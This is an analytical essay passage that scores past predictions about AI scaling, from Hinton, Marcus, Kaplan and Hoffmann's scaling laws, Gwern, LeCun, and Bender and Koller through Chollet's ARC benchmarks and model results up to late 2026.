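Some of the doubt came from inside the field. In September 2017 Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the calculus step in training, and said, "My view is throw it all away and start again." Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* reproduces the opening of the Axios article. Hinton compares backpropagation with the crude alternative of nudging one parameter at a time and checking whether the network improves, and says backpropagation is about a billion times faster for a network with a billion parameters. Dropping it would have meant dropping the method that made large networks possible.

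Hinton later rejected that reading. In an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), he said that Axios had left out the context. He had been discussing the possibility that the brain does not use backpropagation, and whether its method might also suit machines. He told Ford that it "would be crazy" to stop using backpropagation. He said this before GPT-2 or GPT-3 existed, so their success could not have prompted the clarification.

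Hinton's explanation doesn't cover everything in the Axios article, though. He also said there that he suspected the field would have to get rid of backpropagation for networks to learn without labels. That claim was about machines, and it has been wrong so far, since GPT-3 and every large language model after it learned from unlabelled text by backpropagation. It should count only lightly against him because he offered it as a suspicion.

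Others shared his mood. That same month, MIT Technology Review (2017) wrote that nearly every AI advance its readers had heard of depended on a thirty-year-old breakthrough, and that keeping up the pace of progress would require confronting AI's serious limitations.

Gary Marcus set out such doubts systematically in January 2018 in "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal". He listed ten problems, including that deep learning needed too much data, transferred poorly to situations unlike its training, had no natural way to handle the nested structure of sentences, could not tell causes from correlations, and gave answers that nobody could fully trust. He wanted to keep deep learning but combine it with other tools, especially programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

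Nearly all ten describe systems that existed in 2017, and most of those descriptions were accurate. The other two claims were about the future. Marcus asked whether deep learning was approaching a wall, and the paper implied that it was. He also quoted François Chollet, then a Google researcher, as saying that vision and speech had already entered diminishing returns. The wall was not near. GPT-2 appeared thirteen months later, and GPT-3 fifteen months after that. Marcus later tested GPT-2 on everyday reasoning, and in 2022 he wrote another essay on the wall.

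Marcus also claimed that deep learning would need other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence. Whether he was right is still unsettled and may depend on definitions. For example, a 2026 model that writes and runs a program to check its answer is using symbols and explicit rules, but a neural network wrote the program. Marcus could call that system a hybrid, while a defender of scale could call it a large network using a tool.

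Marcus's complaint that deep learning needs too much data has held up only in part. Networks came to need even more data, and GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, far more than any person reads or hears. Yet after training, it could learn a simple new task from a few examples in its prompt, which Marcus's account gave no reason to expect.

### Scaling laws as forecasts

Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, in a group that Ng had led, published "Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" in December 2017. They studied translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For each task, they trained networks on larger and larger slices of a dataset, chose the best network size for each slice, and plotted the error. On logarithmic axes, the points fell on straight lines, which indicates a power law.

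The exponents relating error to dataset size ran from about 0.07 to 0.35, depending on the task. Doubling the data cuts the error by less than 5% at an exponent of 0.07 and by about 22% at 0.35. Existing theory had suggested exponents of 0.5 or more, so the returns were smaller than expected, but they were regular. Better network designs reduced the error without changing the exponent. Because the returns were regular, a company could estimate from cheap experiments how much a larger dataset would reduce error.

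Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended this work in January 2020. Their language models ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and they fitted a separate law for parameters (N), training tokens (D) and compute (C), each for the case where the other two were not holding the model back:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}\quad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}\quad L(C)=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

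Compute here is measured in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. The compute law held over a factor of a hundred million, the parameter law over a factor of a million, and the data law over a factor of a little more than a hundred.

GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, was the first serious test of the predicted relationship between compute and loss. Brown and colleagues, who built it, found that loss followed the predicted curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. Few claims about AI from that period were both numerical and confirmed so soon.

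Kaplan's team also gave wrong advice about how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data," and concluded that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the data as only C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text.

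In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corrected this in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models". They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to size and data together:

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first number is the lowest possible loss. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Using this and two other methods, Hoffmann's team found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly 3.2 times as much of each.

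Applying the formula to three real models shows what had gone wrong. Gopher was DeepMind's large model from 2021. Hoffmann's team built Chinchilla to test their result, using about the same compute as Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
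| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

GPT-3's shortage of training text raised its loss four times as much as its limited size did. Gopher had 105 billion more parameters than GPT-3, which lowered the loss by about 0.01. Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, beat it on nearly every test, including a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, where Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%.

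The formula's exact constants are less certain than its conclusion. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce it in 2024 and got a higher minimum loss, 1.82, and a loss that fell faster as data increased. Their version still has model size and data growing at roughly the same rate.

Hoffmann's team thought Kaplan's team had got the split of compute between model size and training data wrong because it used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of all lengths, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. The schedule sets how quickly training reduces the size of its adjustments. Porian and colleagues reproduced both teams' results in 2024 and found other causes. Kaplan's team had left the network's last layer out of the compute count, used too long a warm-up for small models, and not retuned the training settings at each size. All three distorted the results for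 small models most, which changed the slope of the line fitted across all sizes.

In their 2020 paper, Kaplan's team noted that two of their laws would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, about three times GPT-3's compute. Beyond that point, the compute law gave a lower loss than was possible under the data law with so little text. They concluded that the trend would have to break at or before that point, though they put the uncertainty at a factor of ten either way. The contradiction came mostly from their own advice to increase data only as C^0.27, where C is compute. At that rate, the data law lets loss fall only as C^−0.026, about half as fast as the compute law requires. If data grows as C^0.5 instead, loss can fall as C^−0.048, and the two laws nearly agree. Developers have since gone far past 10,000 petaflop/s-days by training on much more text, and loss has kept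 falling.

Performance kept improving smoothly over a far wider range of scale than anyone had measured, but the advice on how to divide a training budget between model size and data turned out to be wrong two years later. In the meantime, companies trained models of 175 to 530 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens each, when smaller models trained on more text would have given better results for the same money.

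Neither team had predicted what larger models would be able to do. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used the scores of the eight model sizes in the GPT-3 paper to project how larger models would do on various benchmarks. It cautions that such projections can't be derived directly from the scaling laws for loss.

### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen was one of the few people who immediately saw it as a turning point. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he recalls "no fanfare and much scoffing", and says critics thought it absurd to train a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. He treats the title of one forum post, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", as a summary of the consensus. Six months later the paper had won an award at NeurIPS and, by his account, researchers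 were competing to say they had predicted it.

Gwern is partisan on this question, and a single forum post is weak evidence of a consensus. Reactions also shifted within weeks, as people outside OpenAI began to try the model. By July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was publicly complaining that the hype was "way too much". But in the 2022 survey of language researchers, only 17% accepted the strong claim for scale, which suggests that Gwern was right about how few had been persuaded.

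Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* appeared within days of the paper, and *May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020) lists it among that month's writings. In it, he states the strong form of the idea, that once researchers find a design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He contrasts this with a weak form, which he attributes to DeepMind, that intelligence needs many separate algorithms, each of which can then be made large.

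Gwern's argument for the strong form of the scaling hypothesis is based on what a model still has to learn as its loss falls. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each one. Learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces that to about 5, and learning words reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. Further improvements are harder to learn and reduce the loss only slightly. Learning to match "he" and "she" to the right person saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead saves far less than that. People need about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argued that to close the remaining gap, a model has to learn whatever people use to predict text, including logic and an understanding of other minds.

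He admitted that although the argument proves a model with low enough loss would have to be intelligent, it does not prove that any real model would reach that loss with existing text and computers. He had expected the curve to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, but changed his mind because it had not bent with GPT-3.

Gwern also put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, concluded that OpenAI had roughly halved it, and calculated that a "GPT-4" with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reach 1.24. The 1.24 follows from the published curve, but the halving is a mistake, because the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 is in nats, which are 1.44 times larger. GPT-2's loss in nats was 2.30, so the fall was about 25%, and even that figure compares losses on two different test texts. If anything, the correction strengthens his main point, since a smaller drop in loss had produced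 the new abilities that impressed him. He asked what a further 30% drop would bring, and answered that neither he nor anyone else knew.

The essay's claims about organisations held up badly. Gwern thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race. He also thought DeepMind and Google Brain had the money and hardware to match OpenAI but lacked the conviction, and would not admit their error "until it's too late". In an October 2020 update, he noted that after 152 days nobody else had trained a comparable model even a tenth of GPT-3's size. Both judgements looked right for about a year. Then DeepMind published Gopher, Google followed with a 540-billion-parameter model, and the arms race was obvious after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. By late 2026 Google's models ranked close behind the leaders.

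Gwern's follow-up of May 2022 has the same pattern. He expected the large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and has since marked this as his most important wrong prediction. Several of his technical forecasts were more accurate, such as that video generation would be the next problem that larger models would solve. He has kept editing both essays, usually with dated notes, so anyone scoring them has to separate the original text of 2020 and 2022 from later edits.

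### GPT-4's loss, predicted in advance

GPT-4 was a harder test of OpenAI's curves. According to OpenAI's March 2023 technical report, its researchers trained a series of small models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without looking at any partial results from it, they forecast its final loss on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data. The actual loss was very close to the forecast.

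A forecast that extrapolates ten-thousandfold is unlikely to be accurate by luck. If the loss curve had no floor, an error of 0.005 in the exponent would have put the forecast off by almost 5%. By OpenAI's later figures, loss on its own code differed by only about 8% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The team also tried to forecast GPT-4's programming ability, measured by how often it would solve problems from the HumanEval benchmark. They left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. On another task, which asks whether a bet was wise given what the gambler knew at the time, earlier models had done worse as they got larger. GPT-4 abruptly reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the earlier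 models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

OpenAI published the forecast together with the result and left the units off its compute axis. Outsiders therefore have to take its word that the forecast came first, and can't know whether it made other forecasts that failed. Even so, this is the strongest success of the period, though it is the narrowest kind of claim. The table compares it with the other claims, judged as of December 2026.

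| Claim | Date | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big networks with enough labelled data will match people at split-second perception (Sutskever) | 2014–2015 | Ability | Mostly right |
| Learning is impossible without labelled data (Sutskever) | January 2015 | Ability | Wrong |
| Invent algorithms, don't bet on scale (Bengio, as Ng recalls) | About 2008 | Returns to scale | Not scored: second-hand |
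| Learning without labels probably means dropping backpropagation (Hinton) | September 2017 | Method | Wrong so far |
| Error falls as a power law as data grows (Hestness) | December 2017 | Loss | Right |
| Deep learning may be near a wall (Marcus) | January 2018 | Ability | Wrong, though put as a question |
| Deep learning needs other techniques to reach general intelligence (Marcus) | January 2018 | Human-level intelligence | Open |
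| General methods that absorb computation win in the end (Sutton) | March 2019 | Returns to scale, broad sense | Supported, but very loose |
| Loss falls as a power law as compute grows (Kaplan) | January 2020 | Loss | Right |
| Extra compute should go mostly into larger models (Kaplan) | January 2020 | Division of compute | Wrong |
| Larger networks will show more and more sophisticated behaviour (Gwern) | May 2020 | Ability | Right in the broad sense of scale; less clear in the narrow |
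| GPT-3 is unlikely to start an arms race (Gwern) | 2020 | Growth of compute | Wrong |
| GPT-4's final loss (OpenAI) | Made during training, published March 2023 | Loss | Right |

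## Claims that scaled models would never gain a particular ability

Some critics have claimed that language models would never gain a particular ability, however large they became. These are the easiest forecasts about scaling to check, because one clear success refutes them. The critics' reason was usually that a model trained on text lacks some kind of understanding. That reason may be correct even if the prediction was wrong, so the two need separate scores.

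### Questions that GPT-2 failed

In 2019 Ilya Sutskever told *The New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Gary Marcus responded in January 2020 with *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in The Gradient describing small experiments in which he typed the beginning of a story and let GPT-2 continue it. For a story with two trophies on a table and one more added, GPT-2 gave a total of five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. It correctly gave Greek as the language of someone from Athens, but it gave English for someone from Hamburg and Creole for someone from Mykonos.

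Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words tend to follow one another but could not keep track of objects and events. He treated GPT-2, which had 40 gigabytes of text to learn from and no built-in grammar, as a test of the view, associated with John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience. He wrote that the experiment had failed so far and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. His advice makes sense only if he expected such failures to persist, so later models are a fair test of it, even though he did not say that a larger model would fail the same questions.

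GPT-3 did not change Marcus's mind. In August 2020, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested it on longer stories in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's trousers are stained, and in GPT-3's continuation the lawyer wears a bathing suit to court.

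Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, put most of these questions to a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022 and published the answers in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. Of nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got five clearly right and two arguably right. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, it got four clearly right. Alexander gave it half a point for the question about the lawyer, because in its answer the lawyer still wore the bathing suit but now knew that it was inappropriate. The newer model still answered incorrectly that keys left in a pub would be in the owner's purse.

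These counts probably exaggerate the improvement. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2's answers varied wildly from one trial to the next, and he and Davis disclosed that they had dropped any question that a game built on GPT-3 answered sensibly. If a model answers half of all such questions correctly, more or less at random, and a tester keeps only the failures, the same model will get about half of those right on a second try. Alexander did not rerun the old models as a control, but he tried a similar question alongside each original one, which makes it unlikely that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand.

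In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, Marcus wrote that his main claim, from 2022, had been that scaling training data alone would not solve reasoning or hallucination (making things up). A reader replied that current models get all of his GPT-2 examples right.

Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes Marcus's response right after the rerun. He granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Steven Pinker, the psychologist who had been Marcus's mentor, doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. He added that even if it did, this would not show that human language works like a GPT, or that GPTs were approaching general intelligence. His doubt about the blunders has turned out to be mostly wrong, but his points about human language and general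 intelligence don't depend on it. Alexander agreed that nothing in his rerun proved Marcus wrong about real intelligence.

### Bender and Koller on form and meaning

Marcus argued from examples. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued from a definition, in "Climbing towards NLU", a paper they presented in July 2020. By "form" they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

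$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey with them. In their account, understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it. A language model's training text contains only the expressions, so they concluded that a system trained on expressions alone cannot learn the relation, whatever its size.

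Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the castaways. It manages small talk. Then the other castaway writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with only some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

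"Climbing towards NLU" (2020), by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, reports two tests of GPT-2 in its appendices. Given a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear and armed only with sticks, GPT-2 offered no useful advice. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals". Bender and Koller wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model.

That last claim was already false by the time of the conference. The GPT-3 paper, published some weeks earlier, reported that after seeing a few worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit additions, with the questions written in words. Brown and colleagues also searched the training text for the three-digit sums and found only 17 of the 2,000, so memorization cannot explain the result. GPT-3 was a language model in Bender and Koller's sense, trained only on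 text.

The bear example is less clear. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but they were trained on a great deal of such advice, while the octopus had read only two people's messages. Their success therefore doesn't contradict the story as told, but it does suggest that the octopus's trouble may be too little text, which scaling can fix. The argument was supposed to be that text is the wrong kind of data, however much of it there is.

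A better test would train a model on form alone, taken from a world with a known structure. Kenneth Li and colleagues built such a test in 2022 from the board game Othello. They trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or that a board existed. It learned to make legal moves almost always. Li's team then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong on under 2% of squares, compared with about 26% when the first network had random parameters. When the researchers altered that internal activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match.

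Form alone can therefore teach a network a good deal about what produced it. Bender and Koller could reply that a board position is not a speaker's intention and that the network has never connected its squares to any real board, which is correct by their definition. They also allowed that some text carries more than form, such as a computer program published with tests of its expected output. Real training text is full of such pairings. Allowing this exception protects their principle but leaves it ruling out very little that an actual language model might do.

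### LeCun's pushed table

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022 that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He said this is obvious to people, but he believed that no text in the world explains it.

By the end of that year, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, was giving users the right answer. GPT-3.5 is a cleaner test than later models because it handled only text, whereas GPT-4 and its successors could also learn from images. Nearly all of its training text also dated from before the interview, so it is unlikely to have learned the answer from people discussing LeCun's example.

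LeCun's premise, that a model can learn a fact only if it appears in the text, was also wrong. Physics textbooks explain how friction carries a crate along on an accelerating truck, and a model can apply that explanation to a table. It can also infer the rule from thousands of passing remarks about such things as spilled drinks and shaken desks, even though none of them states it.

LeCun's underlying argument is that people learn most of what they know by watching and handling things. In a March 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes. A large language model's training text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read, comes to about 2 × 10^13 bytes by his count, or one-fiftieth as much.

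But bytes are a poor measure of what someone learns, because what people see changes little from one moment to the next, while what they write down is mostly what they think is worth saying. Children blind from birth receive almost none of those 10^15 bytes and still learn that things on a table move when the table does. They learn this partly by touch, which supports LeCun's view that the senses matter but does not support his arithmetic. He still holds his position on language models. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes him in 2026 as saying that they are "never going to get there" on everyday common sense and planning.

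*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM’s Shoulder*, a 2025 study, gives him some support. (The title refers to a 2021 paper by Bender and others, which called language models parrots that repeat patterns without meaning.) The researchers drew physical concepts as abstract patterns on a grid of coloured cells. Models such as GPT-4o and o1 could describe the concepts well in words but scored about 40% below people at recognising them in the grids. A model can evidently answer correctly about a table and still fail when the same physics appears in another form. But the study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and models have since become very good at another kind of grid puzzle.

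### The image bet

Alexander reran Marcus's questions as part of an argument about image generators. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had just come out, and it often attached details to the wrong subject. If someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor thought solving them would require something close to general intelligence, and the two bet $100 on it.

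Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best image model of the day would make ten pictures for each of five descriptions:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting set in a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
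- an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five descriptions, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If he and his opponent disagreed, Gwern would judge.

DALL-E 2 scored 0 out of 5 in June 2022. Three months later Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had already won him the bet, but reviewers at the data-labelling company Surge AI, who judged the basketball too orange, gave it 1 out of 5. In January 2024 they gave DALL-E 3 a score of 2. Late that year Alexander gave Google's Imagen 3 a score of 3, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave it 4. On 1 June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right, each on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

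The terms were generous, since a model that gets each picture right only one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and so about a 77% chance of succeeding on at least three of five descriptions. GPT-4o did much better than that. But Alexander originally forecast that success would take months, and it took between two and a half and three years. He also predicted that DALL-E 3 would be much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and would solve all these problems. DALL-E 3 failed, and the model that succeeded was a different type of system, a language model that produces images itself.

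In September 2022, Marcus wrote in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that when he spoke of AI hitting a wall, he mostly meant compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* he conceded that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image models had mastered compositionality. He pointed out that the bet's five descriptions had been public for three years and that a company can train a model on any known problem. He asked GPT-4o for a row of five figures, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He also reported that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub with a red basketball on top of a blue frisbee, so it had learned more than the five published descriptions.

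Alexander found a failure of his own with a longer description of a fox. He thinks the model runs out of something like working memory, as a person would after hearing the description once. Marcus thinks the limitation is inherent in language models, and he made a new, checkable forecast that such counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet built a test to get round the problem of familiar questions. In a 2019 paper, "On the Measure of Intelligence", he argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula comes to this:

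$$\text{intelligence} \sim \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet's measure of intelligence has experience in the denominator, and training a model on more data increases its experience. The model may therefore gain many skills without becoming more intelligent by this measure. Chollet expected it to do badly on any task unlike its training data.

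Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows the solver a few pairs of grids, and has its own rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, every area enclosed by green cells turns yellow. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid and get the result exactly right, with no partial credit. Chollet kept some of the puzzles secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that now runs the tests, two people who tried the secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but two people are a very small sample. New York University researchers tested about 1,700 people, who averaged 64% on a public set.

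For five years the results fitted Chollet's argument. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that June, Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why the biggest language model of the following year wouldn't master the test. According to the summary *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet podcast*, Chollet called it an empirical question but was sceptical that the model would succeed.

Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. For the higher score, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. OpenAI had also trained it on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but did not think o3 was a general intelligence. He predicted that it might score below 30% on his next test, which people would still find easy.

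| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7–87.5% | – | – |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | about 10% | – | – |
| May 2025 | o3 (as released) | 53% | 3% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Best models at launch of ARC-AGI-3 | – | – | under 1% |
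| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% standard |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

GPT-4.5's result is the most useful for judging Chollet's original claim, because it was OpenAI's largest pretrained model up to then and lacked o3's training in reasoning. It scored about 10%. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that Chollet takes this as clear evidence that bigger models alone don't gain this ability, and credits o3's success to adapting while it works on a problem. The evidence up to 2025 supports him if scale means only the size of the pretrained model, but he was wrong within months if it also includes reinforcement learning and inference.

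Chollet was right that o3 would struggle with ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. The model scored 3%, far below even his forecast. But the test stayed difficult for models for only a little over a year. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle. In a *Fast Company* article reposted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet complained that companies were generating huge numbers of practice puzzles to try to anticipate every possible task, which he called "preemptive brute forcing."

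ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win, and scores higher for using fewer moves. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and people solved all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, compared with 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The gap between two tests meant to measure the same ability supports Chollet's suspicion that models had improved more at one type of puzzle than at new puzzles in general.

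Part of the gap, however, came from the software around the model. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. An adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the history when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup. On the adapted setup, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

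ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the September model, 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapted one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the parameters are identical in both. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models, because they all get the same software. The adapted one seems fairer for a comparison with people, since human players don't forget what they were thinking after every move. With that setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, and it says it was wrong.

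In November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the adapted setup and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Mowshowitz, quoting ARC Prize, gives standard-setup scores of 70.3% for Astra and 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Weaker models still score much lower on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

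By then Chollet was no longer predicting that models would fail. In February 2026 he had expected them to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how hard companies tried. After GPT-6 Astra, he said that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for human-level AI (Pixel Magazine, *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI*, 2026).

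### Leaked answers, understanding and new methods

Defenders of the sceptics often say that the answers leaked into the training data. This is plausible for any single published question, and it is why Marcus's original prompts are no longer a useful test, but it explains much less of the overall record. The sums used to test GPT-3 were almost entirely absent from its training text, GPT-3.5 was trained on text that mostly predated LeCun's example, and ARC's best scores come from puzzles that the organisers never published. Practice on similar puzzles is a more serious concern. In late 2025 ARC Prize's testers noticed that a Google model, given only grids of numbers, used ARC's own colour code in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it, so the model had clearly seen a lot of ARC material. Even so, people also practise for tests, and a model that solves an unseen puzzle after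 training on a million others has learned something general, though the training is very expensive.

Another defence is that a model can pass a test without understanding. One version leads to a new forecast, that a model without understanding should fail when a tester changes the wording or format, and the 2025 study of physical concepts found such failures. In the other version, no behaviour could ever count as understanding. No test result could refute that view, but then GPT-2's mistakes about cookies were never evidence for it either. Marcus, Bender and Koller offered models' failures as signs that they lacked understanding, so they have to accept later successes as evidence of understanding, even if not as proof.

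The strongest of the three objections is that later models were more than scaled-up versions of old ones. The version of GPT-3 that Alexander used in 2022 had extra training on examples written by people, and OpenAI never said that it was larger than the original. o3 learned to reason by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model it describes to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. How much of the progress still counts as scaling is a separate question. The objection helps Chollet, whose claim was about making the same kind of model bigger. It doesn't help Bender and Koller with their example of a sum, because GPT-3 was essentially a larger GPT-2. It doesn't help LeCun either, because he ruled out any machine trained on text, "as powerful as it could be", which includes machines built with better methods.

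| Claim | As worded | Deeper thesis | State of the thesis, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's failures call for a different approach (Marcus, 2020) | Wrong about the examples, though he set no deadline | Text prediction does not produce a reliable model of the world | Weaker, still open |
| No pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" (Bender and Koller, 2020) | Failed at once | Form alone cannot teach meaning | Safe by definition; predicts little |
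| No model trained on text will learn that an object moves with a pushed table (LeCun, 2022) | Failed within a year | Physical common sense comes mainly from the senses | Open |
| Image models will not place objects as described by June 2025 (Vitor, 2022) | Failed | Compositionality needs something close to general intelligence | Open for long descriptions |
| Scale will not produce skill at new puzzles (Chollet, 2019–2024) | Held for pretraining up to 2025; failed for scale in the broad sense | Intelligence is efficiency in learning, not skill | Survives as a definition |

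Of the claims that have survived, Chollet's is the most useful because it still concerns something measurable. GPT-6 Astra learned a new game in fewer moves than people needed, but it had vastly more prior training than any person, and Chollet's formula counts that experience too. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It does not call Astra a general intelligence on this definition, because the ARC games have fixed rules and clear goals, which most real work lacks.

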